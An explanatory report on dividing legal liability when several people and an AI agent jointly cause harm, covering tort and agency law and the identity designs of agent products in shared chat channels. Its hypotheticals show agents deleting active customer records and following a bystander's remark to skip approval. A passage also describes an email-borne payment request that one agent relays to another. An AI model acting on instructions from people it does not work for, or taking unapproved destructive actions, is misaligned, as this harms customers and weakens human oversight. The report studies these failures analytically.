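# Who is responsible when several people and an AI agent together shaped what the agent did

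## The people behind an agent's action and the legal terms for sharing responsibility

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, a web browser or a database. In a workplace, several people usually shape what it does. For example, one employee might let it use their login, another might ask it to do something, and a third might have left a note in a file it reads, while the company decided in advance what it may do without approval. If the agent's action costs someone money, exposes their private data or harms their reputation, their claim usually falls under civil law. The most relevant branches are tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and agency law, which covers acting on another person's behalf.

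Suppose an architecture firm uses an AI agent. Dana, the office manager, has connected it to her email account and the shared drive. Omar, an architect, asks it to send three builders everything they need to price a new clinic. A week earlier, Lee, a freelance cost consultant, left a note in the project folder saying that "it" was ready to go out, by which Lee meant the drawings. The firm's settings let the agent send mail outside the office without anyone's approval. Acting on Omar's request and Lee's note, the agent attaches the whole folder and sends it from Dana's address. The folder also contains the highest price the client is willing to pay. All three builders bid close to that figure, and the clinic costs the client $100,000 more than it would have.

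*Blended input* is instructions and content from more than one person that an agent combines into one action. Dana is the *credential holder*, the person or organisation whose account, password or access token the agent uses. Omar and Lee are *contributors*, the people whose words shaped the action. The firm is the *deployer*, which put the agent into service and set its permissions and defaults. The *system provider* built the office product, and the *developer* trained the underlying model. The client is the injured third party. It can sue the firm on their contract, but it has no contract with Lee or the two technology companies, so it must sue them in tort.

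These parties control very different things, as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community for this discussion paper. The developer chooses the training data, runs safety tests and builds in limits on unsafe output. It does not control how customers prompt the model, though it can cut off those who reach the model through its servers. The system provider writes the product's standing instructions, picks its tools and decides whether to offer approval features. The deployer decides what the agent may read, write or delete, and where to put *confirmation gates*, points where the agent must get a human's approval before continuing.

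IMDA places the people who use the agent in a single class of end users, who word the prompts, watch the work and approve steps. When several people's input is blended, members of that class control and know different things. Dana can narrow or withdraw the login but may never see Omar's request. Omar words the request but may not know whose account will send the mail. Lee controls one sentence in a file and wrote it for human colleagues. The client controls only what it gave the firm.

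### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay, or who must explain it and put it right. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four similar senses, drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal, moral, legal-liability and role responsibility.

Causal responsibility applies most widely. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. Dana's connection, Omar's request, the permissive setting and the agent's choice of attachment all meet this test. So does Lee's note, if the agent relied on it. Blame applies more narrowly, since Dana may have done nothing careless and Lee's colleagues would have understood the note. The duty to pay can fall on someone who is not to blame, as when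 an employer must pay for an employee's mistake.

The duty to explain and repair is closest to role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. The firm should tell the client what went out and ask the builders to delete it. Dana may be the only person who can open the sent mail, and she can have a duty to help without owing any money. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. They rule out legal duties and liability because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, and moral duties and blame because it cannot choose to act differently. Whether an agent could still carry a percentage of the fault is a separate dispute.

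### Negligence and strict liability

The client's most likely tort claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The elements IMDA lists are much the same across common-law countries. The defendant must have owed the claimant a *duty* of care and *breached* it by falling below the required standard. The breach must have *caused* a loss that is not too remote, and the claimant must prove the amount.

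The firm clearly had a duty to its client to take care with the client's papers. The developer has never heard of the client, and a court could well find the relationship too distant, especially because courts are slower to recognise a duty where the loss is purely financial. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, took a comparable view in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm and makers of task-specific applications often to owe a duty. It considers developers of general-purpose models less exposed to liability when the harm comes from unforeseeable or poorly tested uses further down the supply chain.

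*Foreseeability* limits liability to what a reasonable person could have anticipated. A risk of harm must be foreseeable for a duty to exist, and the type of harm must be foreseeable for the loss to be recoverable, but the manner in which it happens generally need not be. In IMDA's example, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, yet it would foresee that the agent could lose people money. By the same reasoning, nobody at the architecture firm had to foresee a misreading of Lee's note. It is enough that a reasonable person could have foreseen that an agent with access to the whole drive and to outgoing mail might leak something confidential. The type of harm is sometimes hard to distinguish from its manner, though, and if an agent causes an unforeseeable type of harm, possibly nobody is liable.

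Causation normally means that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. This test can be awkward to apply when several people's input was blended. For example, the agent might have attached the whole folder even if Lee had written nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the taskforce's statement, explains a looser rule that English law has for some such cases. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient alone, a claimant may succeed by showing that a party "materially contributed to the damage". The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this rule for AI harms.

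Negligence is *fault-based* liability. Under *strict liability*, a defendant whose defective product or hazardous activity caused the damage is liable even if it took every sensible precaution. SCL reports that in England, strict liability for products typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. An office agent sold as software would not be covered, so the client would have to prove fault.

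### A loss of 100, divided 60/30/10

Under *comparative fault*, a court divides a loss among the parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. Suppose the court assigns 60 percent of the client's loss to the firm, 30 percent to the system provider, whose product mailed entire folders without a warning, and 10 percent to Lee. Dana and Omar have no separate share here because the firm is legally responsible for its employees' carelessness at work.

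Under *several liability* each party owes only its own share, so the client collects 60 from the firm, 30 from the system provider and 10 from Lee. Under *joint and several liability* the client may recover the whole 100 from any one of them. If it chooses the provider, the provider pays 100 and then claims *contribution* of 60 from the firm and 10 from Lee, so it bears 30 itself. As long as everyone can pay, each party bears the same amount under both rules, which differ only in who has to collect from whom.

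Now suppose the firm is bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Situation | Firm bears | System provider bears | Lee bears | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All can pay, either rule | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Firm bankrupt, several liability | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Firm bankrupt, joint and several, client collects from provider | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Firm bankrupt, joint and several, client collects from Lee | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
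| Firm bankrupt, joint and several with reallocation | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

Somebody has to absorb the missing 60. Joint and several liability exists largely to protect the victim when a wrongdoer cannot or will not pay, as MWL's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws* (2018), a law firm's survey of US states, notes. Under this rule, a freelancer who wrote one ambiguous sentence could end up paying 70. The argument for the rule is that the client did nothing wrong. Reallocation softens the result by spreading the missing 60 in proportion to the remaining shares, which here adds 45 to the provider's share and 15 to Lee's. Brewer's *Where Is the Principle of Fairness* describes such a rule in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute for US states.

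US law has no single answer. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" summarise American law, sets out five tracks: the three above, one that depends on whether a party's share passes a threshold, and one that depends on the type of damages. With a 50 percent threshold, only the firm would be liable for the whole, and because the firm is bankrupt, the client would again lose 60.

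Courts usually set contribution shares either equally or by comparative fault, according to FindLaw. Under equal division, Lee's share would rise from a tenth to a third. MWL found that in most states, a party that settles cannot claim contribution from another wrongdoer unless the settlement also ended that wrongdoer's liability to the victim.

The victim's own carelessness reduces the award. If the client had been 20 percent at fault, it would recover at most 80 percent of its loss. English lawyers call this contributory negligence. The taskforce's statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, describes it as only ever a partial defence and gives as one example a user who failed to step in when an AI system's errors first emerged.

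### Authority, and why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Agency law determines when one person's act counts as another's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the *principal*, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. Lawyers call this second person an agent, but this report uses *legal agent* to distinguish that person or company from an AI agent. A legal agent's *scope of authority* consists of the acts that the principal has permitted or has led others to believe are permitted.

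A legal agent has *actual authority* to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done, even without an explicit order. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but doesn't say how. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The assistant had actual authority to make that choice if the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would want it.

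Someone has *apparent authority* to act for a principal when an outsider reasonably believes they have that authority and the belief traces back to something the principal did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a man who bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, a company that had given the buyer an email address at its domain. The company won. The court reasoned that if an address were enough, even the night watchman could bind the company to the same contracts as its president. Dana's address on the message to the builders is similarly weak evidence that she, or anyone above her, approved its contents.

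A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which is called *ratification*. Typically, the principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act, according to the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under *vicarious liability*, one party pays for another's wrong because of their relationship, without being at fault itself. Employers are liable in this way for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not when the employee is pursuing an independent course that serves no purpose of the employer.

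Current law treats an AI agent as neither a legal person nor a legal agent. DeMott argues that only a person, human or corporate, can hold rights and owe obligations, so a program is an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that agency requires both sides to consent, which today's AI agents cannot do. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, attributes many of the legal difficulties partly to AI's lack of legal personality. Companies have so far been unable to use that lack to avoid responsibility. Frankfurt Kurnit cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected an airline's attempt to treat its chatbot as a "separate legal entity" and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong statements about fares.

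The instrument view disadvantages the user in dealings with outsiders, because the user cannot argue, as an employer sometimes can, that the helper was acting for its own purposes. In tort, it can disadvantage the victim. Vicarious liability requires another person who is liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, according to Mishcon de Reya's report of the taskforce's statement. If a human assistant carelessly mailed the client's folder, the firm would owe compensation however well it had trained and supervised that assistant. If software did the same, the client would generally have to find a person or company that was careless, such as a deployer that chose an unsuitable agent or failed to supervise it. An exception applies to duties that the law does not let anyone delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The party that owes such a duty is likely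 to be liable even if it used the AI with care.

### The problem of principle and the problem of proof

IMDA's group, which tested its ideas on the case of an assistant that hacks a cloud provider for its user, distinguishes two difficulties in dividing liability. One is a *problem of principle*, meaning that even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear who is to blame and in what proportions. Lee's figure of 10, for example, could as easily be 0 or 25, depending on how much care people must take with notes that software may read, and there is no settled practice on that.

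The other is a *problem of proof*. Often the injured party cannot establish the facts, because the inquiry costs too much, takes too long or is blocked by trade secrets. The client would need to learn whether the agent opened Lee's note, and whether the flaw lay in the request, the product or the model. The agent's written reasoning is uncertain evidence. IMDA warns that such text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Proof is harder when one agent passes work to others. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

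IMDA's members disagreed about how new this problem is. Some thought that courts already manage such disputes through comparative and contributory negligence, and that hard evidence problems are not unique to AI. Others thought that the technical complexity and the imbalance of information make agents a distinct case. Good *provenance*, a record of where each instruction, permission and decision behind an action came from, would help the client prove that the agent had read Lee's note and acted on it. The court would still have to decide whether that makes Lee 10 percent at fault.

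## An agent in a shared chat channel: whose credentials and whose instructions

Many companies now put AI agents into workplace chat programs such as Slack and Mattermost. A channel in these programs is a running conversation that all its members can read. Someone gives the agent a task by mentioning its name in a message, and the agent works in a thread under that message, where colleagues can add to the task.

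Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example from Claude Tag, its agent for Slack channels. Jordan asks Claude what is still open before a product launch. Four minutes later, Sam replies in the thread with an instruction to include last week's vendor quotes. Sam doesn't mention Claude by name, but Claude adds the quotes. Anthropic explains that anyone in the channel can redirect a running task this way.

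An agent with a single user can use that user's accounts. It then has the same access as the user, and its actions appear under the user's name. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons why this fails in a shared channel. First, agents now schedule work for later and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. Second, when three engineers and a product manager steer the same task, no one person's permissions are right for all of it.

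*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) states the problem formally. Each user has a level of authority and a priority weight, set from outside. The agent must choose an action that serves several users' goals at once, within two hard limits: it may not favour the user with less authority when two requests conflict, and it may reveal a user's information only to people the access policy allows. This works only if someone has ranked the users. Colleagues at one company might agree on a ranking, but a channel that joins several companies may not have one.

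### Priya's token, Marco's request and Lena's remark

Suppose a delivery firm hosts a channel for its business partners and runs an AI agent there. Priya, who works for a wholesaler, has given the agent an access token, which works like a password and lets it edit the wholesaler's customer database. Marco, who works for a marketing company, asks the agent to clear out the stale records before a mailing. Lena, an outside consultant, replies in the thread that the agent doesn't need to check with them. The delivery firm has turned confirmation gates off by default, so the agent doesn't have to stop for approval.

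Marco uses "stale" to mean the records of customers who have closed their accounts. The agent takes it to mean records that nobody has edited for a year, so it also deletes those of active customers whose standing orders never change. One of these customers stops receiving supplies and loses $120,000 before anyone restores its record.

Priya never asked for a deletion. Marco did, but he didn't choose the account or how the agent interpreted the word he used. Lena had no access to the database, yet her remark may be the reason the agent didn't ask Marco what he meant. The ranking rule above would not have helped, because nobody with more authority had told the agent to check, so Lena's remark didn't conflict with any instruction.

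### Using the requester's credentials

Under one simple rule, the agent uses the credentials of whoever wrote the latest message, so its permissions change from one message to the next. Lena wrote last, so the agent would attempt the deletion with her credentials and the database would reject it. If Priya then wrote "thanks, everyone", the agent could carry out Marco's request with Priya's permissions.

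Mattermost avoids this by fixing the identity when the task starts. *Multiplayer Tool Calling* defines four roles for a tool call (one use of an outside program by the agent). The *initiator* is the person who triggered the agent, the *approver* may accept or reject the call, the *executor* is the identity under which the tool runs, and *observers* are the other people in the channel. The initiator is always the approver and executor too.

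In Mattermost's example, Maya asks the agent to look up a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, while Raj watches. The agent uses Maya's Jira token, and the tool runs only if she presses Accept. The server rejects anyone else's attempt to accept, even an administrator's. Raj can see which tool the agent is trying to use, but not the details of the call unless Maya shares them.

For each tool, administrators choose whether the agent asks every time, runs the tool automatically in private messages only, or runs it automatically everywhere. Mattermost recommends asking for any tool that writes data. As an exception to the rule about credentials, some tools use a key that an administrator has set up for everyone instead of personal logins. For those tools, Maya still controls whether the call happens, but the shared key determines what the call can do.

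### Using an account that one person connected

Companies can build workspace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT. When people use one of these agents in Slack, all of its apps must use shared connections, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says this is because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls on the agent.

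OpenAI recommends connecting a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. An agent's builder can connect a personal account instead, but OpenAI warns that other people may then be able to trigger actions through it. The agent asks for approval before it writes anything unless the builder changes the setting to "Never ask". The builder can also restrict particular actions, for example by letting the agent email only addresses at one company.

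By default, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets builders choose whether an agent uses their own credentials or those of the person using it. Microsoft warns that with the builder's credentials, a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. Administrators can forbid the use of the builder's credentials, but agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is there to sign in.

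### Giving the agent accounts of its own

In a channel, Claude Tag normally acts under its own accounts, which an administrator sets up in each connected system. The administrator also decides what Claude may access from each channel. According to Anthropic, Claude then has the same access whoever asks. It has a separate identity in each private channel and uses a single identity across all public channels. Claude never holds the passwords or keys. When it contacts an outside system, a checkpoint on the network compares the request with the administrator's rules and adds the credential only if the rules allow the request.

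This separation has not been complete in practice. The security company Tenable examined the product shortly after its launch in June 2026. According to its *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), Claude had its own account on the code-hosting site GitHub, but for services such as Google Drive it reused the login of the administrator who had connected them, so it was again using one person's account.

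Anthropic has also made it possible for Claude to use a member's own credentials in a channel, for tasks that the member personally requests and after the member agrees. Anthropic records this work under the member's name and designs Claude to treat other people's messages in the thread as information about the task, not as instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* still limited the use of members' own accounts to private messages.

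By default, Claude doesn't answer in channels that include guests or people from another company. An administrator can change this, and outsiders can then give Claude tasks. Anthropic warns that they can also use any tools attached directly to that channel.

### The same deletion under each design

The table shows what would happen to Marco's request under each design. In the last row, the wholesaler has given the agent its own database account, so the agent doesn't use Priya's token.

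| Credentials the agent uses | Name in the database log | Who or what could stop the deletion | Whose influence the log doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the latest writer | Lena, for a failed attempt | The database, which refuses Lena | Marco, the delivery firm |
| Those of the initiator (Mattermost) | Marco | The database, if Marco has no right to edit it; Marco, if the agent must ask | Lena, the delivery firm |
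| Those of Priya, who connected her account | Priya | Priya, by limiting or cancelling the token; the delivery firm, by requiring approval | Marco, Lena, the delivery firm |
| The agent's own (Claude Tag) | The agent's service account | The administrator, by granting less access; the delivery firm's staff, with a Stop button | Marco, Lena, the administrator |

Under Mattermost's rules, Marco could see the tool call's details before accepting it and might notice that it covered every record untouched for a year. Priya probably knows the data better, but she would see only the tool's name and could not reject the call. If the delivery firm had set the tool to run automatically everywhere, as in the example, Marco would not get to decide either. Mattermost writes that a tool's side effects "belong to the initiator", but that is a rule for software, and a court could still ask who had switched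 off the approval step.

If the agent uses Priya's token, nobody can tell from the log which deletions were hers and which were the agent's. She can cancel the token, but that stops the agent only if she notices in time and the cancellation takes effect during the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that in long chains of agents, checking permissions when the task begins isn't enough. A change of permissions has to interrupt the agents while they work.

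With Claude Tag, the effect of Lena's remark depends partly on where she writes it. If she replies in a thread that Claude is part of, Claude can treat her remark as a request. If she writes it elsewhere in the channel without mentioning Claude, Claude sees it only as context. Guests can't approve a tool request, even by clicking the button, but that safeguard would not help here. With confirmation gates off, Lena only needs to persuade the agent not to ask for approval. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit Claude to people in chosen roles. Claude can then still read replies from anyone else, but it doesn't act on them.

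When Claude receives a task in a channel thread and posts a message outside that thread, a line under the message names the person Claude sent it for. Anthropic uses the name of whoever last addressed Claude in the thread. If Claude announced the clean-up in another channel, that line could name Lena, even though Marco had asked for it. Slack's *Agent design* recommends such labels so that readers know a human authorised the action, but when several people have steered the agent, a single name can mislead readers about who authorised it.

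### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before AI agents. It got its name in 1988 from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file where it would write information for finding errors. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in that folder.

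Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the error information to it. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It should have used the customer's authority for the customer's file and its own authority only for the statistics. He did not blame the code that wrote the error information, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

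Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer could pass the compiler a capability for their own file, but not one for the billing records, because they wouldn't have it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise definition for AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a user or agent and a resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses a resource at a user's request although

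(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent answers using its own access.

Marco's request fits this definition only if he has no right to edit the wholesaler's database. In that case, the agent is a confused deputy when it deletes records for him with Priya's token. If he does have that right, the only mistake is that the agent misread "stale". The customer loses $120,000 either way. The definition also leaves Lena out, because it depends only on the permissions of the user who started the task.

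AI agents differ from Hardy's compiler in three ways, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). An agent's decisions depend on how people word their input and can vary between runs. The authority behind an action passes through a longer chain, which can include people, companies, other agents and outside services. A harmful request can arrive as text in an email or document instead of an explicit command.

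The paper describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had only allowed it to read. The second agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can check which program is calling, but it can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

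Lena was not attacking anyone, but the agent could have acted on her remark in much the same way. This is likely because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes, developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. Mattermost lets only the initiator approve a tool call in order to prevent this kind of failure. If Raj could press Accept, the tool would run with Maya's credentials at Raj's request, which Mattermost calls "a confused-deputy pattern".

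Hardy's explanation of the Tymshare incident suggests looking at whoever combined a powerful permission with an open way of giving instructions. In the example, Priya connected a token that could delete records, and the delivery firm let people from several companies direct the agent without a confirmation gate. Both helped cause the loss, but whether they were negligent depends largely on what they could reasonably have foreseen. If Priya had connected her personal account through OpenAI's or Microsoft's product, the company's published warning would make it harder for her to argue that nobody could have expected others to act through her account.

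### What a separate identity gains and what it hides

When an agent has its own accounts, nobody in the channel can use it to get at a colleague's private files, which Anthropic presents as a main advantage of the design. An administrator can also end all the agent's access by cancelling one identity, and the agent can keep working after everyone has logged off. The database log also separates the agent's actions from people's, which helps in deciding who is responsible. Priya no longer has to explain a deletion she didn't make, and the victim can ask which administrator gave the agent the power to delete records.

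Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, objects that this identifies who acted but not who authorised the action. For example, a product manager who lacks permission to restore an earlier version of some software could have the agent do it, which Borah calls "authorization laundering". Borah also objects that the connected systems record Claude's name instead of the requester's. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the criticism.

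However, Anthropic's own documentation supports much of it. Anthropic acknowledges that a member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, and calls this unusual but necessary for agents that serve a team. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* told administrators that no log listed every task and who had asked for it. They had to trace an action through Slack threads and the logs of each connected service.

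The complaint about hidden people is the weaker of Borah's two objections. Marco's and Lena's messages are missing from the database log, but they remain in the session transcript. Anthropic also keeps guests' messages in the transcript, even if someone later deletes them in Slack. A log that names only the agent is incomplete, but using Priya's token would be worse, because the log would then mislead readers by naming someone who had nothing to do with the deletion. A transcript still can't establish how much Lena's remark influenced the agent, which is one reason engineers are developing better audit logs and tokens that record who delegated what to whom.

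The objection that low-privilege members can do more through the agent than they could alone is harder to answer. Tenable stresses that joining a channel gives a person no new permissions. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that when a public channel has access to something, the rules for joining the channel become the real access control. Both can be true, because a new member gets no rights in the database but can instruct an agent that has them. The distinction makes little difference to a customer whose record is deleted this way. Slack instead advises that an agent should not be able to use information that the person invoking it couldn't open.

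Anthropic plans an additional check that would bring Claude Tag closer to Slack's advice. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allowed it. If Marco had no right to edit the database, the check would prevent the deletion. But when several people steer the agent, someone must decide whose permissions count. If only Marco's count, Lena can still influence what the agent does with them. If everyone's count, a single reply from Lena could block work that Marco is entitled to request. Administrators can already limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may do, but this also makes the agent less useful to everyone else.

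If Marco did have the right to edit the database, none of these permission checks would have prevented the loss. Someone would have had to see which records the agent was about to delete. Slack recommends that an agent show a preview of what it plans to do and get explicit confirmation before it deletes content. It also warns that when agents ask too often, people learn to click through without reading. So a firm could reasonably turn off confirmation for routine tasks, but turning it off for deletions in another company's customer database would be harder to justify.

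## One worker, two employers: how tort law splits responsibility for shared control

Human workers also take orders from more than one organisation. When a building firm hires a crane, the crane often comes with a driver who stays on the crane company's payroll but lifts what the building firm asks for. If the driver carelessly injures someone, an employer must usually pay, and a court has to decide which one. The delivery firm's chat channel raises a similar question, because the firm supplied the agent and people from other companies told it what to do.

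### Mersey Docks: the lender stays liable

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a House of Lords case officially reported in 1947, the harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver worked the crane carelessly and injured a man from a third company who was checking the cargo. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports, the authority paid the driver and only it could dismiss him, while the stevedores directed his operations. The authority's regulations stated that drivers it hired out "shall be the servants of the applicants", here the stevedores.

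The House of Lords nevertheless held the authority liable. To shift responsibility to the hirer, a regular employer had to meet a heavy burden of proving that the hirer had the right to control how the driver did the careless act, and the stevedores had only told him what to lift. The UK Supreme Court, in *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), later said the test was so strict that responsibility could hardly ever shift, and suspected that the judges had intended this.

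### Viasystems: both employers pay

English courts first accepted that two employers could be liable for the same worker after an accident described in Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2006). Thermal Transfer was installing air conditioning in Viasystems' factory and had subcontracted the ductwork to Darwell. Darwell got its labour from another firm, CAT, which sent a fitter, Megson, and his assistant, Strang. Horsley, a self-employed fitter, supervised both men for Darwell. Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings. On the way back, Strang crawled through a section of duct instead of using the boards laid out for access. He set off the sprinklers, and the water caused extensive damage.

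The trial judge held CAT alone liable, because courts had assumed since 1826 that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's careless act. In 2005 the Court of Appeal found that no binding decision had established that rule. It held both companies liable because Megson, who worked for CAT, and Horsley, who worked for Darwell, were both entitled to tell Strang how to work.

The two judges gave different reasons for this result. Lord Justice May applied the Mersey Docks test of who could give orders about how to do the work, and accepted that two employers could both meet it. Lord Justice Rix doubted that control should decide the matter. He asked whether the worker was so much a part of both employers' work, business or organisation that both should in fairness be liable for his negligence. In his view, employers are liable because they start an activity and profit from it,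 and because they can insure against the risk.

The Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in its 2012 case. Brothers from a Catholic teaching order had allegedly abused boys at a school. The order had sent the brothers there, but the school's managers, who were separate from the order, employed them. Without asking whether the managers had more control, the court found the brothers' relationship with the order close enough to employment for vicarious liability. In Mersey Docks, the decisive question had been who controlled how the employee worked. The court observed that an employer today typically controls what an employee does, not how, because many employees have skills that nobody above them shares.

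Darwell and CAT each had to bear half of the loss. Estates Gazette's *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* reports that one of the judges, May, thought a court would probably always have to divide the loss equally, because vicarious liability does not depend on an employer's blame. His fellow judge Rix agreed on equal shares, but assumed that neither company had added to the loss through its own conduct or that of its other employees.

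*Vicarious vicarious liability* (Neyers, 2006), a message to a mailing list for tort scholars, quotes Neil Foster's objection to the decision. Horsley was self-employed, so as far as the judgment shows, Darwell may have employed nobody, yet it had to pay as an employer would. If directing a worker through an outsider is enough to make a company liable, it is hard to say how little involvement would be too little. This is even harder to say in a chat channel, where anyone can direct the agent with one message.

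### American rules on borrowed workers

American lawyers call the firm that lends a worker the *general employer* and the firm that borrows the worker the *special employer*. The *borrowed-servant rule* determines when responsibility passes from the general employer to the special employer. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), the Arizona Supreme Court quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency under which either firm "or both" may be liable.

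States differ on what the lending employer must give up. Under the model jury instruction in UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2023), a North Carolina lender stays responsible unless it completely surrenders control over both the work and how it is done. Justia's *CACI No. 3706. Special Employment* explains that in California, the borrower becomes solely liable once the lender gives up all right of control.

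The Restatement suggests several factors for deciding who had control, including how far an employer can direct the details and timing of the work, how the work relates to the borrower's business, how much skill and supervision it normally needs, how long it lasts, who supplies the equipment and how payment is made. The Arizona Court of Appeals considered these factors in *Cleveland v. Marco Crane* (2021), a case much like *Mersey Docks*. A construction company had rented a crane with an operator. One of the company's workers, Cleveland, signalled that a load of wood sheeting was free when he had undone only one of its two straps. The operator followed the signal, and the sheeting broke and knocked Cleveland onto a concrete slab.

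The court did not hold the crane company liable, although the company owned the crane and employed the operator. The operator alone decided how to work the crane, but the construction company decided when and where to move the wood. The rental contract gave the construction company exclusive control, and both companies had acted that way. The site supervisor had described himself to the operator as his "boss".

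So on similar facts, the English lender paid and the American one did not. But *Cleveland* is not a precedent, and Arizona courts do not always follow what a contract says about control. In *Tarron*, the contract reserved control to the lender, but there was evidence that the borrower had actually directed the workers, and the Arizona Supreme Court refused to treat the contract as decisive. A company that shares an AI agent therefore can't rely on its terms of service alone to settle who controlled the agent.

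### Legal agents with several principals

Separate rules cover what a legal agent owes to several principals at once. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, two or more people can appoint the same legal agent for one matter, which makes them *coprincipals*. A legal agent can also, if authorized, appoint a *subagent* to do part of the job, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A legal agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them must deal fairly with each, which includes telling each about the others and about any facts likely to affect their judgment.

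Suppose a human assistant had received Marco's request to clear out the wholesaler's stale records. Marco and Priya would be coprincipals only if both had appointed the assistant for that job. Priya had only supplied a token. But the Restatement also requires a legal agent to follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated. The wholesaler could have designated Marco without naming him, if Priya had authority to speak for it and knew that everyone in the channel could give the assistant work. If the clean-up counted as a transaction between the two companies, the assistant would also have had to tell the wholesaler that the request came from outside, which might have prevented the loss.

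### Who directed the task, who directed the manner and who could forbid it

Marco directed the task in the channel, but nobody fully directed how the agent did it. Marco chose an ambiguous word, Lena said the agent needn't check, and the agent decided which records were stale. The delivery firm could have forbidden the deletion by requiring approval, and Priya could have prevented it by limiting her token, but Lena had no power to forbid anything.

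The table treats the agent as a worker lent by the delivery firm (the lender) to Marco's employer, the marketing company (the borrower). The wholesaler could also be an employer because the work was on its database.

| Approach | Delivery firm | Marketing company | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersey Docks | Liable, because it never handed over control of how the agent worked | Not liable, because Marco only said what to do | Not liable |
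| *Cleveland* | Liable if its settings count as real control during the task | Probably liable, because Marco chose the task and the time | Not liable |
| May in Viasystems | Liable | Liable if Marco was entitled to say how to do the clean-up | Liable if Priya was entitled to forbid deletions |
| Rix in Viasystems | Liable | Liable if the agent was a regular part of its business, but probably not for a single request | Liable if the agent regularly maintained its records |

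Lena runs no organisation that the agent was part of, so she would be liable only if her own remark was careless.

If the delivery firm and the marketing company were both vicariously liable and split the damages equally, each would pay $60,000. But Rix's assumption would probably not hold, because the delivery firm had turned off the confirmation gates and Marco had worded the request. A court would then have reason to compare what each party did.

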